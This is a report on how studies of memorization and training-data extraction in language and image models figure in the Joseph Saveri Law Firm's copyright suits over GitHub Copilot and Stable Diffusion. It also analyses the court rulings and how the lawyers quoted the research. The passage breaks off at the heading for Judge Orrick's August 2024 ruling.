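# Memorization research in the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's lawsuits against AI companies

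## The lawsuits and what memorization studies measure

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, in San Francisco, is a firm of antitrust litigators, according to ADTmag (2022), a trade publication for software developers. In November 2022, the firm began suing AI companies on behalf of people whose work the companies had used to build their models. Its co-counsel in most of the earlier cases is Matthew Butterick, who describes himself as a writer, designer, programmer and lawyer. The firm had brought ten such suits by the end of June 2025, according to *Denial v. OpenAI complaint* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright litigation. The firm brought two more that October. The cases fall into three groups, depending on whether the model learned from code, pictures or text.

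The firm and Butterick filed the first case, on behalf of programmers, on 3 November 2022. They sued GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, its owner Microsoft, and the AI company OpenAI. The plaintiffs, who sue under the name J. Doe, had published code on GitHub under open-source licences. *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (Butterick, 2022) counts eleven such licences, all of which require credit to the author. The plaintiffs' main claim is that Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, reproduces licensed code without the credit or the licence terms.

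On 13 January 2023 the same lawyers sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt for the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. The suit is about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. In *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*, Butterick (2023) argued that the model stores compressed copies of the images it learned from. This is a version of the model-as-copy theory, the claim that a trained model is itself an infringing copy or derivative of the works used to train it.

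The largest group of lawsuits concerns language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI on 28 June 2023. The comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey sued both OpenAI and Meta on 7 July, and Fortune (2023) called theirs the highest-profile suits of a busy few weeks. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), the firm sued NVIDIA and Databricks in March 2024 and Apple and Salesforce in October 2025; a June 2025 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft is for writers of articles and other texts that are not books. The main claim in all these suits is that the companies copied the plaintiffs' writing without permission in order to train on it, often from "shadow libraries", websites that distribute pirated books. The early complaints against OpenAI and Meta made several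 other claims, including that the companies removed authors' details. The complaints against NVIDIA, Apple and Salesforce have a single count, direct infringement.

### Technical and legal terms

Training data are the text, code or images a company uses to build a model. A typical language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text (a token is a word or part of one). After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the prediction closer to the actual next token. Much of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar, facts and the usual way to write a loop. But it also memorizes some training examples, meaning that it retains them closely enough for the right prompt to make it reproduce them.

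Researchers test for memorization through extraction, which means prompting the model and comparing its output with the training data. Output that matches a training example exactly is called verbatim, and output with small differences is called near-verbatim. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because another prompt might have worked. Duplication is the number of times the same example appears in the training data. It can be high for popular code, which other programmers paste into their own projects, and very low for obscure code.

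Section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it unlawful to remove or alter copyright management information (CMI) without authority. CMI includes the author's name, the copyright notice, the licence terms and similar details attached to a work. In the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Second Amended Complaint* (2024), the programmers accuse the defendants of removing attribution, notices and terms from their code and then distributing it through Copilot. Some courts have added an identicality requirement, under which there is a violation only if the copy without the CMI is identical to the original. Where a judge applies that requirement, a claim can depend on whether the output is verbatim or near-verbatim.

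A plaintiff in federal court also needs standing, which means an actual injury or a substantial risk of one. A programmer can show an injury by pointing to his own code in Copilot's output. Without such an example, he has to argue that Copilot is likely to reproduce his code, and much then depends on how often models reproduce their training data and under what conditions.

The amount of proof a plaintiff needs depends on the stage of the case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they make a plausible claim. The artists met that standard in August 2024. According to the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, the court found it plausible that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of its training images, but did not have to decide whether it does. Summary judgment comes later, after the parties have exchanged evidence, when the judge asks whether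 any real factual dispute is left for a trial. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria granted Meta partial summary judgment in the authors' case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that he criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers for offering too little evidence of one kind of market harm. A published study of another company's model may be enough to make an allegation plausible, but at summary judgment a plaintiff will usually need evidence about the defendant's own model.

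### The 2022 study of language models

Researchers were studying memorization before the lawsuits began. In 2020 a group led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini queried GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and identified by hand about 600 memorized examples from its 40 gigabytes of training data. This gave a lower bound on the amount of memorization, but an extremely low one, 0.00000015% of the data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues set out to find a better bound. They revised the paper in March 2023, and the programmers' lawyers later relied on it in the Copilot case. Its main advantage over the earlier work was that the team had the training data of the models it tested, and so could prompt them with text from that data.

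Their definition of memorization is strict. A string of text *s* is extractable from a model *f* with *k* tokens of context if some *k*-token string *p* comes directly before *s* in the training data and *f* produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding means choosing the most probable token at every step.

The paper uses a phone number as an example. Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and an experimenter gives the model the first four words, so *k* is 4 if each word counts as one token. If the model's most likely continuation is 555-6789, the number is extractable with four words of context. If the model gets even the last digit wrong, it is not. Extending the example shows why *k* matters. If the data contained a thousand different people's numbers after those same four words, at most one could be extractable at *k* = 4, because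 greedy decoding gives only one answer. The rest could be extracted only with a longer prompt, such as one that includes the owner's name.

Carlini and colleagues applied the definition mainly to the GPT-Neo family, four openly available models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters (the largest is also called GPT-J). All four were trained on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of books, web pages, open-source code and other text. Testing every sequence in it would have taken more than thirty years on a single graphics processor, so the team drew samples of about 50,000 sequences. For each sequence, they gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens and counted a success only if it reproduced those 50 exactly. Fifty tokens of this text average 127 characters, or about 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence.

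A model can match a text exactly without having memorized it. Any competent model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4", for example. To find out how much of the text was this predictable, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the examples, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The GPT-Neo model of similar size, with 1.3 billion parameters, completed about 40%. Most of that gap must come from GPT-Neo's training on The Pile.

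Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of sequences that the model reproduced, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the results for the four models almost perfectly. The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times in The Pile, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. Longer prompts also made more sequences extractable. With 50 tokens of prompt, the team could extract 33% of the sequences from the 6-billion-parameter model, and with 450 tokens it could extract 65% from the same model. The researchers used the term "discoverability phenomenon" for the finding that some memorized text can be extracted only with a long enough prompt.

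Percentages like 40 and 65 are easy to misread because they come from a sample that Carlini and colleagues deliberately weighted towards duplicated text. For each sequence length, they grouped strings by how often they occurred and took 1,000 from every group. For example, they took as many strings that occurred between 724 and 861 times as strings that occurred between six and eight times. Heavily duplicated strings are extremely rare in The Pile itself, so a plain random sample would have caught almost none of them and could not have shown the effect of duplication. But the weighting also means that the absolute percentages mean little, as the team cautions readers.

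The researchers drew a second sample uniformly at random to estimate the absolute level of memorization, and the rates were much lower than in the first sample. Given sequences of 1,000 tokens, GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model, reproduced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time, and the smallest GPT-Neo model did so 4% of the time. The rate was 2% for the largest GPT-2, which had not trained on The Pile. The researchers estimated that at least 1% of The Pile, or about 8 of its 825 gigabytes, is extractable from GPT-J but not from GPT-2.

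The 1% is the share of the training data that a model reproduces when an experimenter who already has the text gives it the exact words before the missing passage. Few users do that, at least on purpose, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary use. Commercial systems also tend to pick each token partly at random, and the study left out random sampling to find as much memorization as possible. However, its counting rule excludes near-verbatim passages and passages that the model copied from elsewhere in the training data. When the team accepted a match anywhere in The Pile, the share for strings repeated 100 times rose from 15.8% to 32.6%.

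How far the figures apply to other models is less certain. In the paper's replications, larger models memorized more in every family, but the amounts varied widely. The 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google family that learns by filling in gaps, memorized 3.5% of sequences repeated 100 times, against 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. Removing duplicates from a training set cut memorization from 3.6% to 1.2% for strings that had occurred fewer than 35 times, but did nothing for strings that had occurred more than about 100 times. Any method of finding duplicates in hundreds of gigabytes will miss some. The 66-billion-parameter model in the OPT family, which was trained on a deduplicated collection that only partly overlaps with The Pile, memorized a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Careful preparation of the data might explain that, or the difference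 between the two collections, but the researchers could not tell which without OPT's training data.

In this paper, Carlini and colleagues expected memorization to get worse as models grow, unless developers take steps against it, and they thought that much larger models probably memorize many sequences that occur only a handful of times. They also wrote that the models they tested rarely memorized text that occurs just once. The prediction about larger models is relevant to a plaintiff whose novel or code library exists in thousands of copies online, but a plaintiff with a single obscure repository would have to address the finding about text that occurs once.

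### What later work changed

Researchers have since extended extraction to images and whole books. A more basic dispute arose in 2025 and 2026 over whether extraction measures memorization at all. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, pointed out that a person can get a language model to produce almost any string, and that a model may correctly answer a sum it has never seen. They proposed measuring memorization in bits instead. On their definition, a model has memorized a text to the extent that the text takes fewer bits to encode with that model than with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 50 with the model under test, the model under test has memorized 150 bits of it.

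Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store around 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size that trained on some 7,000 gigabytes of text. At that capacity, it could not have stored anywhere near all of its training data, even with compression, but the estimate doesn't show which works it did store.

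Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, agree with Morris and colleagues that extraction is hard to interpret as direct evidence of memorization, but disagree about whether memorization or generalization comes first. Morris and colleagues hold that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. Wang and colleagues, working with small models and artificial grammars, found that models generalized from the start and that memorization took over later. For the lawsuits, the difficulty of interpreting extraction probably matters more than the order. This difficulty is greatest for short or conventional text, such as a routine function that many programmers would write in much the same way, and very small for a long, distinctive passage of a novel, which a model is unlikely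 to produce from general patterns of English.

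## GitHub Copilot and verbatim code

The programmers suing GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI have amended their complaint twice. The version that the Joseph Saveri Law Firm filed in January 2024 contains their fullest evidence that AI coding tools reproduce training data. It concerns Codex, a model that OpenAI released on a limited basis in August 2021, and Copilot, which ran on a modified version of Codex.

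### The examples in the complaint

In the most detailed example, the lawyers gave Codex the prompt `function isEven(n) {`, the first line of a JavaScript function that checks whether a number is even. Codex wrote a function that repeatedly subtracts two from the number until it reaches 0 or 1. It then added tests that the prompt hadn't asked for, which ran the function on 50, 75 and −1 and gave the expected answers as true, false and "??".

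The question marks point to *Eloquent JavaScript*, a textbook by Marijn Haverbeke, as the source. The book sets this function as an exercise and prints the same three tests, with "??" where the reader is supposed to work out the answer. Haverbeke's solution contains the same function that Codex produced, apart from line breaks. A model with general knowledge of JavaScript might have arrived at the function on its own, but it would be very unlikely to produce the "??", so Codex had almost certainly memorized the tests.

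This is good evidence of memorization, but it doesn't help the plaintiffs much. Haverbeke isn't one of them. As the lawyers acknowledge, many readers of the book keep their answers in public GitHub repositories, so the text is heavily duplicated, and models memorize that kind of text most. Copilot also answered the same prompt with a single line that checks whether dividing by two leaves a remainder. The lawyers traced that line to another online book, *Mastering JS*, but it is the usual way to write the test, and many programmers would write it without having seen the book.

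A third function, which checks whether a number is prime, has a similar problem. As printed in the complaint, Copilot's version is identical to the one in the textbook *Think JavaScript*, but it is also a standard beginner's method. The lawyers argued that Copilot offers it because most functions called "isPrime" work that way, which suggests that Copilot reproduced a common pattern at least as much as it suggests copying from one book.

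For longer and more distinctive code, the lawyers relied on Twitter posts. In one, a user reported that Copilot had reproduced well-known code from the game *Quake III* verbatim, without its open-source licence. In another, Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, gave examples of Copilot producing his code without the licence or any credit. The complaint doesn't describe the prompts used in either case or present the code as a plaintiff's.

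Three of the five plaintiffs, Does 1, 2 and 5, have examples of their own. The lawyers gave Copilot part of a plaintiff's code and compared its suggestion with the rest, which is essentially the extraction test that Carlini and colleagues used. Given the first few lines of Doe 2's code, Copilot suggested a continuation that the lawyers call identical except for cosmetic differences. They also say that Doe 2's arrangement of the code appears in only one place on GitHub. If so, the example is more striking than the textbook ones, because Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely memorize text that occurs once. The public version of the complaint blacks out the code to protect Doe 2's identity, so outsiders can't judge how distinctive it is or how much of it the prompt revealed.

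Copilot's output matches Doe 1's code less closely. It kept the comments almost word for word but changed the code and introduced mistakes. Doe 5's examples are software tests. Given the first test in one file and the name of the second, Copilot produced what the lawyers call a verbatim copy of the second. They accepted the suggestion and typed the name of the third test, which Copilot also completed, with different line breaks. Yet the lawyers introduced this example as one of "multiple modified copies".

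The plaintiffs also made a broader concession, that Copilot's output is often verbatim but "even more often it is a modification". They had reason to concede this because open-source licences require credit for modified copies too, so modifications add to the number of licence breaches. But the concession badly damaged their claim under Section 1202(b).

### GitHub's 1% figure and its filter

The complaint also quotes GitHub's estimate, from internal research, that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions may contain a snippet longer than about 150 characters that matches the training data. Carlini and colleagues also arrived at a figure of 1%, but theirs is a share of the training data, not of suggestions, so neither figure can be calculated from the other.

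The lawyers used GitHub's 1% figure to estimate a minimum number of violations. Copilot had 1,200,000 users in June 2022. If 1% of them had each received matching output once, there would have been 12,000 instances. The lawyers argued that each instance violates the DMCA three times, because Copilot leaves out the attribution, the copyright notice and the licence terms, for a total of 36,000 violations.

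The calculation applies a percentage of suggestions to the number of users, which would be right only if every user had received exactly one suggestion. If the average user had received 100, GitHub's rate would imply 1.2 million matching suggestions, or 3.6 million violations by the lawyers' method of counting. The lawyers called 36,000 an extreme underestimate, which is surely true if it is taken as a count of matches.

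The estimate could still overstate the number of violations. A snippet of 150 characters might be boilerplate that appears in thousands of projects, or it might come from code whose owner asks for no credit. The calculation also assumes that one suggestion without a licence counts as three violations, which is a legal question. Even a very large total doesn't show whether any of the matching code belonged to Doe 2.

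In July 2022 GitHub gave users a setting to block suggestions that match public code. When the setting is on, Copilot compares each suggestion and the surrounding code with public code on GitHub, in stretches of about 150 characters. The lawyers argued that GitHub would have no reason to offer such a filter unless Copilot produced verbatim copies. They objected that users can leave it off, while the programmers whose code might be copied have no say. They also called it "essentially worthless" because it checks only for verbatim matches, although their next paragraph quotes GitHub documentation saying that it also blocks near matches.

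The lawyers also accused GitHub of tuning Copilot to avoid verbatim output. Language models usually have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly they choose each token. The complaint alleges that GitHub chose a temperature that would produce small cosmetic variations as often as possible, to get around the filter and hide the copying. The lawyers alleged this "on information and belief", which means they had no direct evidence of it. There is also an ordinary reason to set the temperature above zero, since it lets a tool offer several different suggestions.

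### Judge Tigar's rulings

Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court in Northern California first ruled on the case in May 2023. The original complaint gave no example of Copilot reproducing any plaintiff's code, so he held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek damages for past harm. But he found a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code in the future, which gave them standing to seek an injunction. He also let the main Section 1202(b) claims go ahead, because the plaintiffs had alleged enough to suggest that the companies designed the tools to remove CMI.

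The plaintiffs then amended their complaint to add the examples from Does 1, 2 and 5. The companies objected that the plaintiffs had manufactured their own injury by typing in their own code, and that no real user would enter such prompts. Judge Tigar replied "Maybe so" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), dated 3 January, but held that this didn't defeat standing. A person can seek out an injury and still sue over it, as the Supreme Court had accepted in a case about a "tester". Does 1, 2 and 5 could therefore seek damages, but Does 3 and 4 could not because they still had no examples.

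The Section 1202(b) claim then failed because of the same examples. Judge Tigar adopted the identicality requirement that the companies had argued for, citing earlier decisions by district courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. He noted that the plaintiffs themselves had described the output with terms such as "modified format" and "variation", and he quoted their concession that modifications are more common than verbatim copies. He doubted that new facts could fix the problem but gave the plaintiffs one more chance.

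In the second amended complaint, the lawyers added two main arguments. One was based on Copilot's filter for matching code. The other cited the study by Carlini and colleagues to argue that larger models memorize more, so verbatim output would become more likely as GitHub moved Copilot from Codex to GPT-4, a bigger model. Judge Tigar rejected both arguments on 24 June 2024 in the *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). He wrote that the filter doesn't make Copilot more likely to produce an identical copy of the plaintiffs' works, and that the plaintiffs hadn't explained why any verbatim output would be more than short, common boilerplate.

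The judge found the Carlini study unpersuasive for several reasons. It did not concern the plaintiffs' works, and it was "not exclusively focused on Codex or Copilot". It also did not negate the plaintiffs' concession that Copilot's output is more often a modification than an identical copy. He read the study as showing at most that a user could in theory prompt Copilot to produce code matching someone else's, and noted that the plaintiffs had tried this with their own code and failed to get an identical copy. He dismissed the Section 1202(b) claim with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not amend it again.

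The first two reasons are sound, and the second is an understatement, because Carlini and colleagues didn't test Codex or Copilot. The third is weaker, because verbatim output can be common even if modified output is more common, which is what the plaintiffs had alleged. The statement that they had failed to get an identical copy is also hard to reconcile with Doe 5's second test, which the complaint describes as verbatim without qualification. Judge Tigar had mentioned that allegation in January. He may have thought that one test is too small a part of a program to count as a copy of the work, but he didn't explain, and the lawyers' own label of "modified" made the example easy to overlook.

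### Two misleading quotations

Both the plaintiffs' lawyers and Judge Tigar quoted the Carlini study misleadingly. In the complaint, the lawyers quoted its prediction that memorization will probably get worse as models grow, but left out the condition that ends the sentence, "at least without active mitigations". The omission matters because the same complaint describes a mitigation that GitHub had already introduced, a filter on the output. The filter doesn't remove anything the model has memorized, but it can stop some of it from reaching users, and the lawsuit was about what reached users.

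Judge Tigar misread the only sentence about Copilot itself that he quoted from the study. He wrote that the study "concluded" that Copilot rarely emits memorized code in benign situations, and does so mostly when a user prompts it with long excerpts very similar to the training data. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Copilot "reportedly" behaves this way, citing Ziegler (2021) for a result that was not their own.

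That source appears to be GitHub's own study of "recitation", published on its blog on 30 June 2021, the day after it released Copilot to a limited group. If so, the judge credited independent researchers with a finding by one of the defendants. The finding may well be right, since it agrees with Carlini and colleagues' observation that longer prompts made more text extractable from other models. But a company's reassurance about its own product deserves less weight than an outside test, especially on a motion to dismiss.

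The plaintiffs' lawyers had also quoted the GitHub post, for a different purpose. It reports that Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a text that appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. According to the complaint, early versions of Copilot sometimes produced licences and copyright notices, until GitHub changed the product. The lawyers presented this as evidence that leaving out copyright management information was deliberate. But a licence that Copilot produces in an empty file isn't tied to any particular programmer's code, and the lawyers admitted that the notices weren't always accurate.

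Correcting the quotation would probably not have saved the claim. Under the identicality requirement, the plaintiffs had to plausibly allege that Copilot would reproduce their own code exactly, and a study of other models could support that allegation only indirectly.

### The dispute over identicality

Judge Tigar allowed an immediate appeal on 27 September 2024, according to *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024). In October, the plaintiffs filed their request with the Ninth Circuit, *Petition for Permission to Appeal Order Certified Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)* (Saveri and Butterick, 2024). The question on appeal is whether Section 1202(b) covers only identical copies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. Lower courts had disagreed on this. A federal court in Texas held in 2023 that the section isn't limited to identical copies,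 while Judge William Orrick sided with Judge Tigar in the Stable Diffusion case.

The best argument against the requirement is that it is easy to evade. A company could strip an author's name from a program, change one variable and avoid liability under the section. Language models make this worse because they can produce small variations without anyone intending them. The argument for the requirement is that, without some such limit, any work that resembles another and doesn't credit its author could give rise to a claim. Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, proposed keeping the requirement for language models in particular, arguing that when output exactly matches the training data, the removal of CMI is clear and the developer could have avoided it.

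Authors Alliance (2025) took a middle position in its brief in the appeal, arguing that Section 1202(b) covers exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations, because making an adaptation does not remove CMI from a "copy" of the original. By September 2025, the defendants' opponents, Saveri, Young and Butterick (2025), wrote in *Appellants' Reply Brief* that the defendants had abandoned strict identicality on appeal.

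### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The appeal court heard the case in February 2026 and ruled against the programmers on 16 September. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote the three-judge panel's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. The panel first held that the plaintiffs had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. In describing their case, Miller mentioned the "essentially verbatim" examples and the allegation that identical output becomes more likely as the model grows, for which the lawyers had cited Carlini and colleagues.

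The claim failed instead because, in the panel's view, the plaintiffs' own account showed that Copilot doesn't remove or alter CMI. The complaint describes Copilot as producing the most likely completion of a prompt from statistical patterns in its training data. The panel concluded that Copilot creates new works that never contained any CMI. Similarly, someone who writes out a chapter of a book from memory without naming the author may infringe copyright, but hasn't torn out the book's title page.

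The panel upheld Judge Tigar's dismissal, but where he had compared the output with the original, it looked for facts showing that someone had removed CMI from an existing copy. In a passage quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), the panel held that it isn't enough to allege that a similar or derivative work lacks the CMI. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting the defendants, added that the ruling isn't a blanket defence for AI-generated code. By its account, the court recognized that similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI.

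On that reading, a claim no longer fails automatically because the match is only near-verbatim, but an exact match isn't enough to establish the claim. A future plaintiff could instead use extraction to argue that output repeating a long, distinctive program exactly is a copy and not a new work. That argument would need much stronger evidence than output that reproduces a textbook function for testing whether a number is even.

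The plaintiffs also tried to argue that the companies had removed CMI earlier, when they prepared the code for training. This "input" theory might have avoided the problem, since the files on GitHub did carry licences and authors' names, and a plaintiff could have tried to prove the removal without showing that Copilot reproduces anything. But the panel held that the plaintiffs had forfeited the theory because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they hadn't given the court sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. The panel therefore did not decide whether stripping CMI from training data violates Section 1202(b).

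Supporters of the defendants were pleased with the result. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called it a big win for internet users and programmers and described the lawsuit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Mullin was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had also filed a brief.

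The appeal left two contract claims in place, one against all the defendants for breaching the open-source licences and one against GitHub alone for selling the licensed code. OpenAI had asked Judge Tigar to dismiss the licence claim in 2024, arguing that credit is a condition of the licence and that breaking a condition gives rise only to a copyright claim. He held that a programmer may choose to sue for breach of contract instead. He struck out the plaintiffs' requests for punitive damages and the companies' profits on these claims. Neither the identicality requirement nor the panel's reading of "remove or alter" applies to a contract, and the plaintiffs say their licences require credit for modified code as well as exact copies. The near-verbatim output from Does 1, 2 and 5 may therefore be more useful to them on the contract claims than it was under the DMCA.

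## Stable Diffusion and the extraction of training images

The artists suing over Stable Diffusion filed their complaint on 13 January 2023. Their main technical evidence became a study published seventeen days later. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) showed that Stable Diffusion could reproduce some of its training images almost exactly. The lawyers and the judge call it the "Carlini paper", after co-author Nicholas Carlini, who also led the study of language models cited in the Copilot case.

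In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed every claim except that Stability AI had infringed copyright by copying images for training. The artists had also alleged that the finished model contains "compressed copies" of those images, and Orrick told them to define the phrase and support the allegation with facts. They filed an amended complaint on 29 November that relied heavily on academic papers, and in August 2024 he allowed the copyright claims against all the defendants to go ahead.

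### The "compressed copies" argument

Stability AI later filed a copy of the artists' first complaint as an exhibit in *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc.* (2023), a separate case in Delaware. The artists' lawyers alleged that Stable Diffusion stores a compressed copy of every training image, much as a computer folder holds JPEG files, and that it makes new pictures by blending the stored ones. But they conceded that no output was "likely to be a close match" for any particular training image. They said the blending hides the originals, which made their theory hard to test.

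The plaintiffs also misleadingly alleged that for each training image the model finds and stores a sequence of steps for reconstructing it. The training program actually mixes an image *x* with random noise *ε* to make *x*′ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*, where *a* ranges from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The model predicts the noise in *x*′, and the program adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, while the user's prompt steers the result.

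Every training image adjusts the same parameters, so the model has no separate record of each one. The parameters can still retain an image closely enough to reproduce it, as a language model's can with text. Each image has to be tested individually to find out whether this has happened.

The lawyers' most useful quotations came from Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive. He said on a podcast in September 2022 that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into "a two-gigabyte file that can recreate any of those". In another interview he said there were two billion images. On those figures, the average image took up 50 kilobytes and the model has one byte for each. A byte has only 256 possible values, too few to tell two billion images apart. Nasr and colleagues give a smaller training set of 160 million images, which still leaves only about 12 bytes per image.

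So Mostaque's remark can't be literally true of every image, and the defendants argued in 2023 that billions of images could not fit into a working program. But two gigabytes would be enough for 40,000 images of average size, even without further compression, if the file held nothing else. The model could therefore still have memorized a small share of the images.

### How the researchers extracted images

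Nasr and colleagues tested version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million parameters. They first looked for duplicated training images, which models are far more likely to memorize. Comparing 160 million images pixel by pixel would have taken too much computing, so they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. They treated two images as near-duplicates if their lists were very similar.

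They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts, running each one 500 times to generate 175 million pictures. Stable Diffusion starts from different random noise each time, so the same prompt normally gives a variety of pictures. If many of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorized a training image. The team flagged a prompt when at least ten of its pictures all closely resembled one another. To compare two pictures, it divided each into 16 tiles and used the pair of tiles that differed most, because comparing whole pictures had produced false matches between images with the same grey background.

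Finally, the researchers compared the flagged pictures with the originals. They measured the distance between two pictures as the square root of the average squared difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a picture as extracted if it was within 0.15 of a training image. Many matches were much closer. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a near-identical copy of a photograph of her, with a distance of 0.031. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

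The team found 94 images this way and another 13 by eye. It gives the total as 109, although these add up to 107. Based on the published total, the model reproduced about one in 3,200 of the images tested. The rate for the whole training set is probably much lower, because the team had picked the images most likely to be extracted. The team also tried 10,000 of the most unusual images in the training data, which it expected to be easier to memorize than other images without duplicates, and extracted none.

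But the strict definition also leaves out images that might matter in a copyright case. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a recognizable one, but it didn't count because it wasn't close to any single training image. A picture that copies one figure from a painting and changes the background would probably fail the test too. Copyright law doesn't require a pixel-level match, so 109 is best read as a minimum number of near-exact copies, found with one method.

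Most of the extracted images had appeared at least 100 times in the training data. The training program can adjust the parameters towards a picture each time it appears, which would explain why heavily repeated images are the easiest to extract. But the search was biased towards duplicates, and Nasr and colleagues warn that their results overstate the effect. Whether a model has memorized the plaintiffs' work may depend largely on how often other people have reposted it. A popular web comic such as Andersen's *Sarah's Scribbles* is more likely to have been memorized than a painting that appears only on its artist's website.

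Photographs of a recognizable person made up 58% of the extracted images, products for sale 17%, and logos and posters 14%, so most of the images were not art. About a third carried an explicit copyright notice that didn't permit free reuse.

The researchers also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images, or 2.3%, which they describe as significantly higher than the rate for Stable Diffusion. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the top 1,000 images in a collection are likely to be more heavily duplicated than the top 350,000. The test on unusual images is better evidence of a difference between the models. Imagen reproduced three out of 500, all of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none out of 10,000. Nasr and colleagues thought the difference came from Imagen's greater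 capacity, longer training and smaller training set.

### How the artists' lawyers used the research

The artists' *First Amended Complaint* (Saveri, Zirpoli, Young and colleagues, 2023) reproduces several of the extracted images beside their originals. This was a big improvement on the first complaint, which conceded that close matches were unlikely. The lawyers wrote that Carlini had obtained copies "in many instances", but didn't mention how many, or that all the copies came from a search of the most duplicated images.

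The lawyers also changed the meaning of one finding. Nasr and colleagues wrote that "memorization is pervasive in large diffusion models". The lawyers replaced "memorization" with "storage of copies of training images" and put only the end of the sentence in quotation marks. The parties dispute whether memorization amounts to storing copies. In a footnote, the researchers explained that they were using a very restricted definition of memorization, and noted an active debate among technical and legal experts about whether this type of memorization means that a model "contains" its training data. The lawyers quoted the definition from this footnote to argue that a looser one would have produced more matches, but omitted the sentence about the debate.

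The researchers asked whether large models generate novel output or just copy and blend their training images, and wrote that the question "remains open". The lawyers quoted that answer fairly, but a few pages later they treated the same research as support for a "stronger inference" that the models only copy and blend. The study weakens the assumption that these models never copy, but it doesn't show that they always do.

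Other papers add to the technical argument. In May 2023 Ryan Webster used a less strict test and, according to the lawyers, found memorized images in several more models, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and version 4 of Midjourney. His paper is probably the most helpful of these, because the "Carlini paper" had not tested any model that Midjourney had trained. In November 2023 Yaodong Yu and others at Berkeley argued that large image models are unlikely to do anything beyond compressing and interpolating data. Even if this broad theoretical claim is right, a model can compress what many pictures have in common without keeping any one of them.

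The third paper, by Stephen Casper and others, is about style. The team gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts of the form "artwork from" followed by one of 70 artists' names, then used a CLIP model to identify which artist each picture was imitating. It was correct 81% of the time. The lawyers called this another effect of the model's tendency to store copies, but a model could learn to imitate an artist's style without memorizing any of the artist's works. Copyright protects particular works, not a general style, so the paper supports the artists' copyright claims less than the 81% figure suggests.

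The lawyers' own tests have much the same weakness. They asked Stability AI's and Runway's products for a "chef" and a "teacher", alone and then with a plaintiff's name. With Gerald Brom's name, the chefs became gothic, and one served a shrunken skull. Runway's results for Sarah Andersen are more useful to the artists, because the lawyers describe them as obvious variations on the main character of her comic, which is closer to copying something specific. The lawyers could not run the same test on Stability AI's website because it had blocked her name after the lawsuit began. In these tests, they did not try to reproduce a particular work by using its caption as the prompt, which the researchers had done.

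The lawyers also argued that the newer Stable Diffusion XL, with 3.5 billion parameters, must be even more likely than version 1.4 to reproduce its training images. But memorization depends on more than model size, and the lawyers offered no extraction results for XL.

### Judge Orrick's ruling of August 2024

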